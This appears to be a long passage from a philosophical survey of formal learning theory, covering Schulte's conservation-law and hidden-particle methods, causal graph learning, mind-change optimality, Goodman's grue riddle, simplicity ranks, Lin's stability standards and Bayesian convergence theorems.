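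The agreement is less impressive than it sounds. All the reactions in the data conserve the five standard quantities, so the method's laws had to be at least as strict as the standard ones. They also couldn't be much stricter, because Schulte had proved in the 2001 paper that conservation of energy and momentum allows at most six independent conserved quantities if antiparticles carry opposite amounts to their particles. The calculation on real data showed that there was no sixth, which does support the claim that physicists chose the strictest laws their evidence allowed.

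Other sets of quantities fit the reaction data as well as the five standard ones. We could replace baryon number with the sum of baryon number and muon number, and every prediction would stay the same. Schulte and Drew, in *Algorithmic Derivation of Additive Selection Rules and Particle Families from Reaction Data*, found a reason to prefer the standard set. No particle carries more than one of baryon, electron, muon and tau number, so these four quantities divide their carriers into separate families. Schulte and Drew proved that any other four quantities give the same families if they also have this property and, together with electric charge, make the same predictions. Their program recovered the families from the reaction data without using the particles' masses or other properties.

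Most of the data consisted of each particle's most frequent decay. This left out neutrino oscillations, discovered around 1998, in which a muon neutrino can turn into a tau neutrino, violating the conservation of muon number. Schulte notes that physicists now regard such laws as approximate, with very rare exceptions. The method has to drop a law after one exception, so it can't represent the useful fact that muon number is almost always conserved.

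### A hidden particle

Physicists can sometimes find stricter conservation laws by supposing that they have missed a particle. Schulte's *Simultaneous Discovery of Conservation Laws and Hidden Particles With Smith Matrix Decomposition* (2009) gives an example with two particles, K and μ, and two observed reactions, K → μ and K + K → K + K + μ + μ. The second reaction conserves a quantity only if μ carries 0 of it, and the first then requires K to carry 0 too, so no conservation law consistent with both reactions rules out any reaction between these particles.

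Suppose that the second reaction also produced an unseen particle *h*. If K and μ each carry 1 unit of a quantity and *h* carries −2, both reactions conserve it. But K + K → μ doesn't, because the visible total falls from 2 to 1 and unseen *h* particles can only make up an even difference. In effect, the number of visible particles can't change from even to odd under the new law.

Hidden particles can forbid an unobserved reaction only if it can't be built by adding whole-number multiples of the observed ones. K + K → μ + μ is still possible, for example, because it is K → μ happening twice. In the notation above, K + K → μ is (2, −1), which equals 2(1, −1) − ½(0, −2), and half a reaction can't happen. Computing the Smith normal form, a standard calculation with whole-number matrices, shows whether any such fractional combinations exist.

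When Schulte deleted the electron antineutrino from the real data, the calculation showed that a hidden particle would allow stricter laws. With the antineutrino restored, no further particle was needed. Neutrinoless double beta decay, in which two neutrons turn into two protons and two electrons with no other products, should never happen if the electron antineutrino is distinct from the electron neutrino. Whether the two are distinct was an open question when Schulte wrote.

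Schulte's program also suggested a new test, the reaction of an upsilon and a lambda particle to give a proton and an electron. This reaction can't happen whether or not the antineutrino is distinct, so physicists would learn nothing about the antineutrino by failing to observe it. The number of particles called fermions can't change from odd to even. The lambda, proton and electron are fermions and the upsilon isn't, so the reaction would turn one fermion into two.

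### Inferring the structure of the mind from brain damage

Neuropsychologists study which abilities people lose after brain damage, partly to find out how the mind is organized. Some assume that the mind consists of fairly independent modules that pass information to one another. The data are then records of what normal and brain-damaged people can do, and each hypothesis is a diagram of modules and their connections.

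According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Glymour argued in 1994 that no method is guaranteed to find the true diagram, even with exhaustive evidence of this kind, because some different diagrams lead to exactly the same evidence. For example, suppose that reading aloud requires one module to recognize a word and another to pronounce it. If we test only reading aloud, damage to either module looks the same as damage to a single reading module. As in the hard raven problem, no method can tell whether there are two modules or one, even with more patients of the same kind.

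Richer evidence can help, such as the pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. For example, one patient may understand spoken words but not written ones, while another understands written words but not spoken ones. If a patient loses an ability only when a module that ability needs is damaged, then each ability needs at least one module that the other doesn't. The pattern doesn't show whether the two abilities also share modules.

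Jeffrey Bub replied in 1994 that a method can find the structure of a normal mind if we restrict how modules can connect and have complete evidence about behaviour. The method chooses a diagram that allows as few routes between modules as the evidence permits, much as Schulte's method permits as few reactions as possible. But if Bub's restrictions rule out the true diagram and a permitted diagram would produce the same behaviour, we can never detect the mistake from the evidence.

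### Causal graphs

A *causal graph* has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly causes the second. Two variables are *dependent* if information about one changes the probability of the other. In *Mind Change Optimal Learning of Bayes Net Structure* (2007), Schulte, Luo and Greiner treat observed dependences as positive data in Gold's sense. If a statistical test fails to find a dependence, the learner draws no conclusion, because the sample may have been too small.

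Their learner conjectures the graph with the fewest links that accounts for all the dependences found so far. If several such graphs imply different dependences, it makes no guess. If the graphs imply the same dependences, it leaves the direction of some links open. For example, suppose the variables are whether a sprinkler was on, whether it rained, and whether the grass is wet. The table shows the learner's conjecture after each new dependence.

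| New dependence | Conjecture |
|---|---|
| Sprinkler and grass, with or without information about rain | Sprinkler – grass, direction open |
| Rain and grass, with or without information about the sprinkler | No guess |
| Sprinkler and rain, given that we know whether the grass is wet | Sprinkler → grass ← rain |
| Sprinkler and rain, even if we know nothing about the grass | All three linked, directions open |

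After the second row, the grass must have links to both other variables, but the arrows may not meet there. After the third row, the learner concludes that they do. If we know the grass is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on, and this dependence appears only if both arrows point to the grass. The dependence in the fourth row might arise because people leave the sprinkler off on rainy days. The learner then needs a third link and can no longer tell the directions of the arrows, since every graph with all three links implies the same dependences.

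Adding a link adds dependences, so choosing the fewest links means preferring narrower hypotheses, as the palaeontologist did with fossils. A given set of variables has only finitely many graphs, and the learner eventually settles on the right one, except for the direction of any arrows that the dependences can't determine.

This guarantee assumes that the variables' actual dependences are exactly those that some graph implies. The assumption can fail if causal effects cancel out, for example if a drug raises blood pressure through one mechanism and lowers it equally through another. Schulte and colleagues also proved that computing the learner's conjectures is NP-hard, so no known program can do it efficiently for large numbers of variables.

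### Where hypotheses and concepts come from

The model leaves out much of the process of discovery. Schulte's 2005 introduction to the theory includes the possible hypotheses, the possible observations and the standard of correctness in the specification of the problem, so all three are set before inquiry starts. The model therefore doesn't explain where hypotheses come from. Putnam's earlier account had the same difficulty because it relied on an outside supply of hypotheses.

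The particle method can find conservation laws that nobody has listed for it, and can even propose a new particle. But someone must first set it to look for quantities that have a fixed value for each type of particle and the same total before and after a reaction. Physicists took this idea from older conservation laws, and they also used information that the method ignores. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to save the conservation of energy and angular momentum, which do not have fixed values for each type of particle. Physicists could also recognize baryons as a group by their large masses before they had worked out which reactions occur.

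The method also can't reject a reported reaction as a mistake, although it can add an unseen particle to the report. One false report could therefore permanently weaken its laws. The causal learner has the same problem if a statistical test falsely indicates a dependence. In practice, scientists question their data, and their theories affect what they count as data. Schulte admits that there is no absolute answer to which particles physicists observe directly, and lets the program's user decide.

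The historian Thomas Kuhn and others argued that a major change of theory can also change the meanings of scientists' terms. If so, it may be unclear what it means for successive theories to converge to one truth. Kelly responded in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* by extending the model to cases where both the data and the truth of a hypothesis depend on the inquirer's concepts, which may change with the theory she adopts. One can then ask whether her answers eventually become and remain true relative to the concepts she uses at the time.

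This can make success easier or harder. If an ornithologist who accepts "all ravens are black" starts to classify any white bird as another species, her hypothesis is true as long as she accepts it, and she succeeds without learning anything about birds. But if accepting either answer to a question changes her concepts in a way that makes that answer false, no method can succeed. So a relativist about truth can still distinguish questions that inquiry can settle from questions that it can't.

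Kelly's extension answers the objection that convergence makes sense only if concepts stay fixed, but it doesn't explain how scientists invent concepts. To prove that a method succeeds, we still have to specify which concepts the inquirer might adopt, and how the data and the truth would depend on them. A physicist in 1900 could not have included quarks among those concepts, because nobody had thought of them yet.

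## The short-run objection and the answer from changes of mind, 1945 to 2022

In 1945, Carnap raised the problem of choosing between methods that both converge, when he discussed Reichenbach's straight rule. He agreed that a rule for estimating limiting frequencies is inferior if its estimates don't approach them. But infinitely many rules pass this test, including Laplace's, and they give different estimates from the same data. The table compares three such rules, where *m* is the number of successes in *n* trials.

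| Successes | Straight rule, *m*/*n* | Laplace's rule, (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2) | (*m* + 3)/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| 70 in 100 | 0.700 | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| 700 in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.703 |

The last rule adds 3/*n* to the observed frequency. Since 3/*n* shrinks towards 0, the rule converges to the limiting frequency whenever the straight rule does. But after seven successes in ten trials, it estimates a limiting frequency of 1, even though three trials failed. Much worse rules also converge. One estimates 1 for the first million trials, whatever happens, and then follows the straight rule.

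Carnap suggested comparing rules by how much someone betting by them would win or lose, but he admitted that nobody had yet formulated this test exactly. Wesley Salmon tried to exclude the straight rule's rivals directly. In *On Vindicating Induction* he required estimates to satisfy normalizing conditions, such as adding up to 1 across all possible outcomes. After 7 successes and 3 failures, the rule (*m* + 3)/*n* gives 1.0 for success and 0.6 for failure, which add up to 1.6, so the condition excludes it. Laplace's rule gives 8/12 and 4/12, so it satisfies the condition.

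Salmon also required that an estimate not depend on the language used to report the data. Laplace's rule becomes (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 3) for three possible outcomes, so distinguishing two kinds of failure lowers the estimate for success from 0.667 to 0.615, even though the successes are the same. The straight rule gives 0.7 either way. But it can give contradictory estimates for certain artificial predicates, so Salmon had to restrict the predicates too. In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* (1991), he still maintained that Reichenbach's programme could succeed if further considerations were added.

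Two related complaints are that inquiry ends and that the inquirer never knows when she has succeeded. An ornithologist might see 50,000 ravens in her life, but a method that converges may give absurd answers for the first million ravens. The definition of convergence doesn't require her to live forever, but it doesn't rule out such a method either. She needs a standard that restricts what a method may do at every stage.

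The complaint about recognizing success has a different answer. If a signal reliably showed that a method had found the truth, an inquirer could wait for it before giving an answer and would never have to retract one. In *Means-Ends Epistemology* (2001, first published in 1999), Schulte proves that a converging method can avoid retractions only if the observations are certain to settle the question conclusively at some point. So a signal is possible only when the inquirer never has to generalize beyond her data. This doesn't give her the assurance she wanted, but it shows that she can't get it by switching methods.

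### Counting mind changes

Salmon concluded that we must supplement Reichenbach's aim of convergence with norms of rationality that don't derive from any aim. Schulte proposed adding another aim instead, and judging methods by how well they achieve both.

Speed and accuracy cannot help us choose among the methods that converge in the raven problem if we judge each method by its worst case. No method converges uniformly in this problem, so there is no limit on how long any of them may take. There is also no limit on how many wrong answers a method may give, because the first nonblack raven may appear a million observations after the method has settled on "all ravens are black".

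Counting changes of mind separates the generalizing method from contrary ones, because the generalizing method changes its answer at most once. Suppose a contrary method returns "not all ravens are black" for the first ten black ravens and then behaves like the generalizing method. If the twentieth raven is the first white one, the contrary method changes its answer twice, to "all ravens are black" after the eleventh raven and back again after the twentieth. Any method that returns "not all ravens are black" when every raven observed so far has been black can likewise be made to change twice. If the black ravens continue, it must eventually switch to "all ravens are black", and a white raven can then force it to switch back.

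In 1965, Putnam counted changes of answer to classify sets of numbers. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, credits Putnam with the basic idea and notes that computer scientists later used it mainly to classify problems by difficulty. Kelly and Schulte used the idea to recommend methods.

Minimizing mind changes doesn't rule out waiting, since a method that gives no opinion for the first million ravens and then generalizes also needs at most one change. To exclude such methods, Schulte adds a speed requirement that no other converging method reach the truth at least as soon on every possible stream and sooner on some. He proves that a converging method meets this requirement exactly when, at every stage, there is a possible stream on which it keeps its current answer forever. A method that is still waiting fails, because having it guess would speed it up on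 some stream without slowing it down on any other. For the ravens, the generalizing method is the only converging method that meets the speed requirement and never needs more than one mind change.

Schulte compares methods' speed stream by stream but compares their mind changes by the worst case, because a stream-by-stream comparison of mind changes would always favour delay. In his example, researchers believe that some computer program can match human intelligence and have tried a series of programs without success. Before giving up their belief, they might as well try one more program, since if it works they will have avoided a mind change. The same reasoning applies after every further failure, so if no such program exists, they never find out. Judging methods by their worst case avoids this problem, because trying one more program doesn't reduce the largest number of mind changes they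 might need.

### Green and grue emeralds

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is the best-known example of two hypotheses that fit the same data equally well but make different predictions. Goodman called an emerald "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every green emerald examined before *t* is therefore also grue. The evidence that all emeralds are green seems to support equally well the hypothesis that all are grue, which implies that emeralds first examined later will be blue. Before *t*, the straight rule estimates that 100% of emeralds are green and that 100% are grue, but these estimates can't both be right in the long run.

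Schulte considers a version with a separate predicate for each time. Suppose we examine one emerald after another, and write grue(*t*) for the hypothesis that emeralds are green before number *t* and blue from number *t* on. Our background assumptions allow "all green" and grue(*t*) for every *t*, and nothing else. Each hypothesis is correct on exactly one data stream. We can now compare four rules, each of which gives its first answer after one emerald:

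- **Natural:** conjecture "all green" until a blue emerald appears at some number *t*, then conjecture grue(*t*).
- **Grue(3) first:** conjecture grue(3) until an emerald contradicts it, then follow the natural rule.
- **Gruesome:** as long as every emerald has been green, conjecture that all the later ones are blue.
- **Waiting:** give no opinion until a blue emerald appears or 1,000 green ones have appeared, then follow the natural rule.

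The table shows how many mind changes each rule makes.

| Rule | All green | Grue(3) | Grue(5) | Most on any possible stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grue(3) first | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gruesome | Infinitely many | 1 | 3 | Infinitely many |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the grue(5) stream, for example, the grue(3)-first rule conjectures grue(3) after one or two green emeralds. It changes to "all green" when the third emerald is green, then to grue(5) when the fifth is blue. The gruesome rule never converges on the all-green stream, because it moves to a new grue hypothesis after every emerald.

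The grue(3)-first rule does better than the natural rule if the emeralds turn blue at number 3. But like any converging rule that conjectures a future change of colour, it risks having to change its mind twice. If the emeralds stay green, such a rule must eventually switch to "all green", and a blue emerald can then force a second change. A converging rule with at most one mind change therefore never predicts a change of colour that it hasn't yet seen. The waiting rule changes its mind at most once, but isn't fast in Schulte's sense. Schulte credits Kelly with discovering that only the natural rule meets both requirements.

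This argument doesn't depend on "green" being a more natural word than "grue". For a fixed time *t*, call an emerald "bleen" if it is blue and examined before *t*, or green and not examined before *t*. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would express "all emeralds are green" as "emeralds are grue before *t* and bleen from *t* on". That sounds more complicated, but the same observations would contradict it, and each rule would make the same number of mind changes. The argument favours "all green" because of its place among the possible streams. Grue streams can agree with it for as long as we like before turning blue, whereas one blue emerald settles which grue hypothesis is true.

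Kelly contrasts this with the common idea that a hypothesis is simple if a computer can describe it briefly. If an instrument records green as 0 and blue as 1, an all-green stream is a string of 0s, which has a short description. If the instrument instead records whether each emerald is grue or bleen, the grue stream becomes the constant string. A preference for short descriptions would then favour the grue hypothesis, although nothing about the emeralds has changed.

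### Which grue hypotheses to admit

The natural rule's advantage depends on there being infinitely many grue hypotheses. Suppose we allow only "all green" and grue(100), which is closer to how Goodman described the puzzle. We can then avoid changing our minds by waiting for the hundredth emerald. If we insist on guessing before then, either guess may need one change, and the analysis gives no reason to prefer green.

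David Chart showed in 2000 that admitting other hypotheses can even reverse the verdict. His riddle includes emeralds that are green up to some point, blue for a while, and then green forever. In a simple riddle of this kind, the emeralds may all be green, or they may turn blue at number 100. If they turn blue, they may stay blue or turn green again at any later point.

Suppose we have seen fifty green emeralds. Someone who conjectures "all green" may have to change to grue(100) when the hundredth emerald is blue, and change again when a later one is green. Someone who conjectures grue(100) from the start needs at most one change. If the hundredth emerald is green, they change to "all green" and never have to change again. If it is blue, they have to change only if a later one is green. So in this riddle we should conjecture that all emeralds are grue.

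Chart concluded that "means-ends epistemology does not resolve Goodman's problem". In *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, Schulte accepts that Chart's construction is correct, but replies that choosing a hypothesis from a given set is a different problem from deciding which hypotheses to take seriously in the first place. He claims to solve only the problem of choosing, and points out that Chart's example at least proves that his own analysis isn't biased towards green.

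The distinction is sound, but in accepting it we concede most of what Chart needs. People who ask why we should expect green emeralds rather than grue ones want a reason that applies to actual emeralds, and the analysis provides one only after we have decided which ways of changing colour are possible. The riddle just described assumes that emeralds can turn blue only at number 100. If they could turn blue at any number, and could later turn green again, "all green" would once more be the right conjecture. Observing fifty green emeralds does not show which of these sets of possibilities we should start from.

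### Simplicity ranks

The emerald examples suggest a general definition of simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedure that gives each hypothesis a *simplicity rank*:

1. Give rank 0 to every hypothesis that some finite data would establish by contradicting all the others.
2. Set those hypotheses aside. Give rank 1 to every remaining hypothesis that some finite data would establish if one of the remaining hypotheses had to be true.
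3. Set those aside too, and continue with ranks 2, 3 and so on until no more hypotheses receive a rank.

A higher rank means a simpler hypothesis. In Schulte's riddle, a blue emerald after *t* − 1 green ones establishes grue(*t*), so every grue hypothesis has rank 0. Without these, only "all green" remains, so it has rank 1. Similarly, "all ravens are black" has rank 1 and "not all ravens are black" has rank 0. The table gives the ranks for three versions of the emerald riddle.

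| Hypothesis | Blue from any number on | Blue from number 100, perhaps green again later | Blue from any number, perhaps green again later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All green | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Green, then blue forever | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green, then blue, then green forever | Not possible | 0 | 0 |

The ranks explain why the best conjecture differs between the versions. In the middle version, a green emerald at number 100 would establish "all green", but nothing would establish grue(100), because later emeralds could always be green again.

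The main theorem connects these ranks to mind changes:

**Some method converges to the true hypothesis with at most *n* mind changes if and only if the procedure gives every hypothesis a rank, and no rank is higher than *n*.**

The ranks are enough because a method can return the highest-ranked hypothesis that fits the data, and give no opinion if there is a tie. Such a method drops a hypothesis only when the data contradict it, and every later conjecture has a lower rank, so if it starts at rank *n*, it can change its mind at most *n* times. Conversely, if a hypothesis has rank *n*, we can present data that agree with it until the method adopts it. These data can't exclude every rival of rank *n* − 1 or more, so we can continue with data that agree with one of those rivals until the method adopts it instead. Repeating this forces at least *n* changes.

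The theorem also applies to the scientific problems discussed earlier. The rank of a set of conservation laws is the number of independent laws it contains, so the strictest laws are the simplest. With *n* known types of particle, the method that conjectures the strictest laws needs at most *n* mind changes. The rank of a causal graph is the number of possible direct links it leaves out.

The procedure can give the wrong number of mind changes when a hypothesis can be true in very different ways. Suppose we ask whether there are exactly 37 kinds of elementary particle. A method may have to answer "no" while physicists have found fewer, "yes" when they find the 37th, and "no" again when they find a 38th, so Schulte counts two mind changes for questions of this form. But because a 38th kind would establish "no", the procedure gives "no" rank 0 and "yes" rank 1, which suggests that one change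 is enough. We get the right count by splitting "no" into "more than 37" and "fewer than 37". "More than 37" then has rank 0, "exactly 37" has rank 1, and "fewer than 37" has rank 2.

A second theorem links mind changes to Ockham's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Call a converging method *mind-change optimal* if, whatever the data so far, no other converging method has a smaller worst-case number of changes still to come. When a problem has a maximum rank, a converging method is mind-change optimal if and only if it meets two conditions:

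- Whenever it returns a hypothesis, that hypothesis is simpler than every other hypothesis that fits the data.
- It changes its mind only when new data contradict the simplest hypothesis.

If two hypotheses tie for simplest, an optimal method must wait before choosing one. The learner of causal graphs does this when several graphs with the same number of links fit the evidence, because guessing one could lead to an extra mind change if another is true.

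Adding stable belief to convergence does not give the inquirer a complete prescription for the short run, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it does. An optimal method must never return a hypothesis that is more complicated than necessary, but it may withhold an opinion for any finite time. Schulte's requirement of speed would close this gap, but in some problems no method can meet both the stability and speed requirements. If the only hypotheses are "all green" and grue(100), a method must wait for the hundredth emerald to be sure of never changing its mind, but must guess earlier to be fast.

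### Dropping a truth for a falsehood

An inquirer who replaces a false hypothesis with a true one has made progress, but this counts as a mind change just as much as the reverse does. In 2015, the philosophers Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly therefore proposed the narrower aim of avoiding *regressive* mind changes, in which the inquirer replaces a truth with a falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the concern back to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates remarks that true opinions are valuable while they stay but tend to run away.

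The generalizing method for the ravens drops "all ravens are black" only when a nonblack raven contradicts it, so it never makes a regressive change. The contrary method makes one if the twentieth raven is white, because it starts with the true answer, drops it and later returns to it. Any converging method that drops the true answer must eventually return to it, so a method that avoids regressive changes also avoids these cycles.

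Genin and Kelly also use a different definition of simplicity. One hypothesis is simpler than another if any finite data that fit it also fit the other, but not the reverse. "All ravens are black" is simpler than "not all ravens are black", because black ravens fit both and a white one fits only the second. Likewise, any rough measurements that fit a straight line also fit a slightly curved one, so a linear relation between two quantities is a simpler hypothesis than a quadratic one. Genin and Kelly proved that a converging method without cycles never returns a hypothesis while a simpler one still fits the data.

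This aim is easier to defend than minimizing all mind changes, but it rules out fewer methods. The grue(3)-first rule changes its mind twice on the grue(5) stream, but neither change is regressive because "all green" and grue(3) are both false there. The rule makes no regressive changes on the riddle's other streams either. Under Genin and Kelly's definition, "all green" isn't simpler than grue(3), because three green emeralds fit "all green" but not grue(3). But if we ask only whether all emeralds are green, the problem has the same structure as the ravens, and a method without cycles may not answer "no" until it has seen a blue emerald. So someone may immediately predict that the third emerald will be blue, but must wait before predicting that some emerald will be blue. This is strange, because the first prediction implies the second.

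Neither aim decides between the majority rule and the 70% rule in the swan example. Suppose that either almost all swans are white or almost all are black. We can present white swans until a given converging method returns "almost all white", then black ones until it returns "almost all black", and alternate as often as we like before continuing with one colour. We can therefore force every converging method into any number of mind changes, including regressive ones. The procedure for ranks also cannot start, since no finite data establish either hypothesis.

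### From fewer reversals to reasons for belief

Kelly's argument starts from a puzzle about Ockham's razor. Someone who always prefers the simplest hypothesis will prefer it whether or not the truth is simple, so the preference can't indicate where the truth lies, just as a broken thermometer that always gives the same reading can't indicate the temperature. Convergence doesn't explain the preference either, since a method with almost any other initial preference will also reach the truth given enough data. Kelly remarks that saying a bias helps us find the truth because the data eventually overcome it is like saying "a flat tire helps you get to work because you can fix it". He therefore looks for something stronger than convergence that doesn't require simplicity to be a sign of truth. In a comparison reported in the encyclopedia, preferring simple theories is like driving to a town by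 a straight highway when winding back roads also lead there.

In *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, Fitzpatrick (2013) objects that Kelly's argument for the razor does not justify confidence in the recommended theories' descriptions of the world, or the use of those theories in practical predictions. Kelly believes that simplicity supports even our best-tested theories. If so, the problem affects a large part of science.

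The emerald example shows how serious the objection is. Like Peirce's argument about the tides, Schulte's gives no more reason for confidence after a million green emeralds than after one. Schulte compares what could happen to people who follow different rules, not how likely each outcome is. If the emeralds turn blue at number 3, the grue(3)-first rule makes fewer changes of mind than the natural rule.

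Kelly and Genin, in *Simplicity and Scientific Questions*, reply that philosophers have traditionally been too strict about what counts as an epistemic justification. They are right that a reason for following a method can be worth having even if it isn't a reason to think the method's current answer is probably true. An inquirer who wants to reach the truth with as few reversals as possible has such a reason. But it doesn't answer Putnam's objection to Popper that people who act on a theory need grounds to expect it to keep working.

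It is also unclear why an inquirer should care so much about one extra reversal. Schulte mentions Thomas Kuhn's point that scientists have to retrain and re-equip themselves when they change theories. That burden is real, but it is practical and depends on the theories. Giving up a guess about an emerald requires almost no retraining or new equipment. Genin and Kelly's narrower aim avoids this difficulty, because anyone who wants to believe the truth has a reason not to abandon a true belief. But in Goodman's riddle, that aim no longer favours "all green".

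### Ravens that may stay hidden forever

Lin brings mind changes under a more general principle that a method should meet the highest standard of convergence the problem allows. He uses an analogy to explain how this answers Carnap. Someone who may drink or drive but not both, and who has to drive, must not drink. Similarly, a requirement that links early answers to later ones, together with the requirement to converge, can rule out some early answers. For the ordinary raven problem, the linking requirement is *stability*, which means that a method never drops the truth once it has returned it. Genin has developed a version of stability for data that depend on chance.

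Lin's principle matters most in the hard raven problem, where a white raven may stay hidden forever and no method converges in every possible world. Instead of giving up, Lin looks for weaker standards that a method can still meet. He lets the inquirer observe other things besides ravens, so there are many data streams without a nonblack raven, and he combines three requirements:

- **Almost everywhere:** for each hypothesis, the method converges in all the worlds where that hypothesis is true, except for a negligible set.
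- **Maximal:** no other method converges in all the same worlds and in some others as well.
- **Stable:** whenever the method returns the truth, it keeps it from then on.

A set of worlds is *negligible* for a hypothesis if any finite data that fit the hypothesis could be followed by further data that also fit it but rule out every world in the set. For example, the worlds where not all ravens are black but the inquirer never sees a nonblack one are negligible for "not all ravens are black". Whatever she has seen so far, her next observation could be a white raven, which would rule out all of these worlds. This doesn't mean that she can ignore them, because, as Lin points out, each possible world taken alone is negligible in this sense, and it would be absurd to ignore them all.

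The generalizing method meets all three requirements. It converges to the truth in every world except those where a nonblack raven stays hidden forever. Any method that converged to the truth in one of those worlds would fail to do so in the world where the data are the same but all ravens are black. Among the nine combinations of standards that Lin compares, this combination is the highest that any method can achieve in the hard raven problem.

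He also proves that a method that converges almost everywhere can't be stable if it predicts a nonblack raven before seeing one. Suppose a method returns "not all ravens are black" when no nonblack raven has appeared. Since it converges almost everywhere in the worlds where all ravens are black, it must return "all ravens are black" on some continuation of the data that contains no nonblack raven. But those data also fit worlds where some raven isn't black. In such a world, the method returned the truth and then dropped it, so it isn't stable.

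It follows that the method never converges in the worlds where a nonblack raven stays hidden. To be maximal, it must then converge in every world where all ravens are black, as the generalizing method does, so it can't be permanently sceptical either. It can still be sceptical for a long time, because a method that gives no opinion for the first million observations and then generalizes meets all three requirements. Lin has therefore excluded wrong guesses about unseen ravens but not arbitrarily long delay.

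The result also depends on how finely we divide the question. Lin describes a "very hard raven problem" with three possible answers: all ravens are black, not all are black but every raven we observe will be, and some raven we observe will not be black. The worlds and the possible observations are the same as before, but the first two answers now fit exactly the same data. No method can converge almost everywhere for both, so Lin's argument gives no recommendation. He replies that this is the problem of scepticism about the external world, which learning theory was never meant to solve. The reply is less convincing because the hard raven problem also includes worlds where a nonblack raven exists but is never observed. In that problem, these worlds don't count against a method, but only because they share an answer with worlds where a nonblack raven is observed.

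Lin acknowledges that learning theorists may disagree about which standards should count and how to rank them. His choice of where to measure "almost everywhere" makes a large difference. He considers each hypothesis separately, but one could instead consider all possible worlds together. Since a white raven could always appear next, the worlds where none ever appears are then negligible as a whole, including every world where all ravens are black. A rule that returns "not all ravens are black" whatever the data converges to the truth in every other world. It is also maximal and stable, so it meets the revised standard without learning anything.

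Lin mentions the alternative definition and recommends meeting both versions when possible. The generalizing method meets both, but the constant rule meets only the alternative. Someone who accepts only the alternative would therefore find nothing wrong with the constant rule, and the mathematics doesn't show that she has chosen the wrong version. Lin needs a further reason for giving each answer its own chance to be learned. A natural one is that an inquirer who asks a question wants to be able to find the answer, whichever one is true.

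## Bayesian learners and confidence in their own convergence, 1989 to the present

A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to hypotheses. The rules of probability make her certain that these probabilities will converge to the truth, and philosophers disagree about whether this certainty is a strength or a flaw of the Bayesian approach.

### Updating and the convergence theorem

A Bayesian starts with a prior P, which distributes probability over the possible data streams. When she learns data E, she *conditionalizes*, replacing her probability for each hypothesis H with

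P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

In other words, she crosses out the contradicted streams and scales up the rest, as in the dispute over Carnap.

Suppose two learners observe ravens, recording 1 for a black raven and 0 for a nonblack one. Both give "all ones" a probability of 0.01 and divide the other 0.99 among the hypotheses "first zero at time *t*". The fast learner gives each of these 0.99/2ᵗ, and the slow learner gives each 0.99/(*t*(*t* + 1)). After *n* ones, the "first zero" hypotheses not yet ruled out have a total prior probability of 0.99/2ⁿ for the fast learner and 0.99/(*n* + 1) for the slow one. The new probability of "all ones" is 0.01 divided by the sum of 0.01 and this total.

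| Ones observed | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.912 | 0.100 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.910 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | 0.990 |

If a zero ever appears, both probabilities drop to 0 at once. So both learners converge to the truth on every possible stream.

The French mathematician Paul Lévy published the general theorem in 1937. It covers any hypothesis that has a prior probability and whose truth depends only on the data stream. With probability 1 according to the learner's prior P, the learner's probability for the hypothesis approaches 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando traces the philosophical use of such theorems back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954.

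The proof approximates H by a hypothesis about finitely many observations. For any δ > 0, there is a hypothesis A about the first *k* observations such that P gives a probability below δ to D, the hypothesis that A and H have different truth values. If H is "all ones", for example, A can be "the first *k* observations are ones" for a large enough *k*. After *k* observations the learner knows whether A is true, so if D is false, her probability for H is off by no more than her probability for D.

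She is unlikely ever to give D a probability of 0.01 or more. If she does, then D has at least a 1% chance of being true given her data. Since D's prior probability is below δ, the prior probability of her receiving such data is below 100δ. Adding the chance that D is true gives a probability below 101δ that her probability for H fails to stay within 0.01 of the truth. Since δ can be as small as we like, the probability of this failure is 0. The same argument works for any other margin.

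### Certain by her own prior

A third learner gives "first zero at time *t*" a probability of 1/2ᵗ for each *t*, which leaves a probability of 0 for "all ones". If every observation is a one, that probability stays at 0, and she never learns the truth. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because she gave that stream a probability of 0.

Convergence in the limit requires success on every possible data stream, whereas the Bayesian convergence theorem allows a learner to fail on a set of streams to which her own prior assigns probability zero. The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued in 1984 that it would be inappropriate for her to ask why the actual stream isn't in that set, since she is already certain that it isn't. His argument explains why she isn't worried, but it gives nobody else a reason to share her confidence.

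### Earman's conjecture

The fast and slow learners show that some priors succeed on every possible stream. In 1992 the philosopher John Earman conjectured that if any method can solve a problem, some Bayesian method can. If he is right, Bayesians who choose a suitable prior never have to break their rules to reach the truth.

In *Bayesianism and Reliable Scientific Inquiry* (1993), Cory Juhl proved that every solvable problem of a general type has a prior that solves it, although other priors may fail. He also proved that this isn't true for learners with limited computing power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a 1997 paper by Juhl with confirming Earman's conjecture for problems with only two possible observations, such as a green emerald and a blue one.

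We can build a successful prior from the refutable pieces in the characterization theorem:

1. List the refutable pieces of all the hypotheses as R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on.
2. From each piece, choose countably many streams that belong to no earlier piece. Choose enough of them that any finite data that fit a stream of this kind also fit a chosen one.
3. Give every chosen stream a positive probability, but make the later pieces' streams very improbable. After any *n* observations from a stream in Rⱼ that have ruled out all earlier pieces, the surviving streams from later pieces should have at most 1/2ⁿ as much probability in total as the surviving streams from Rⱼ.

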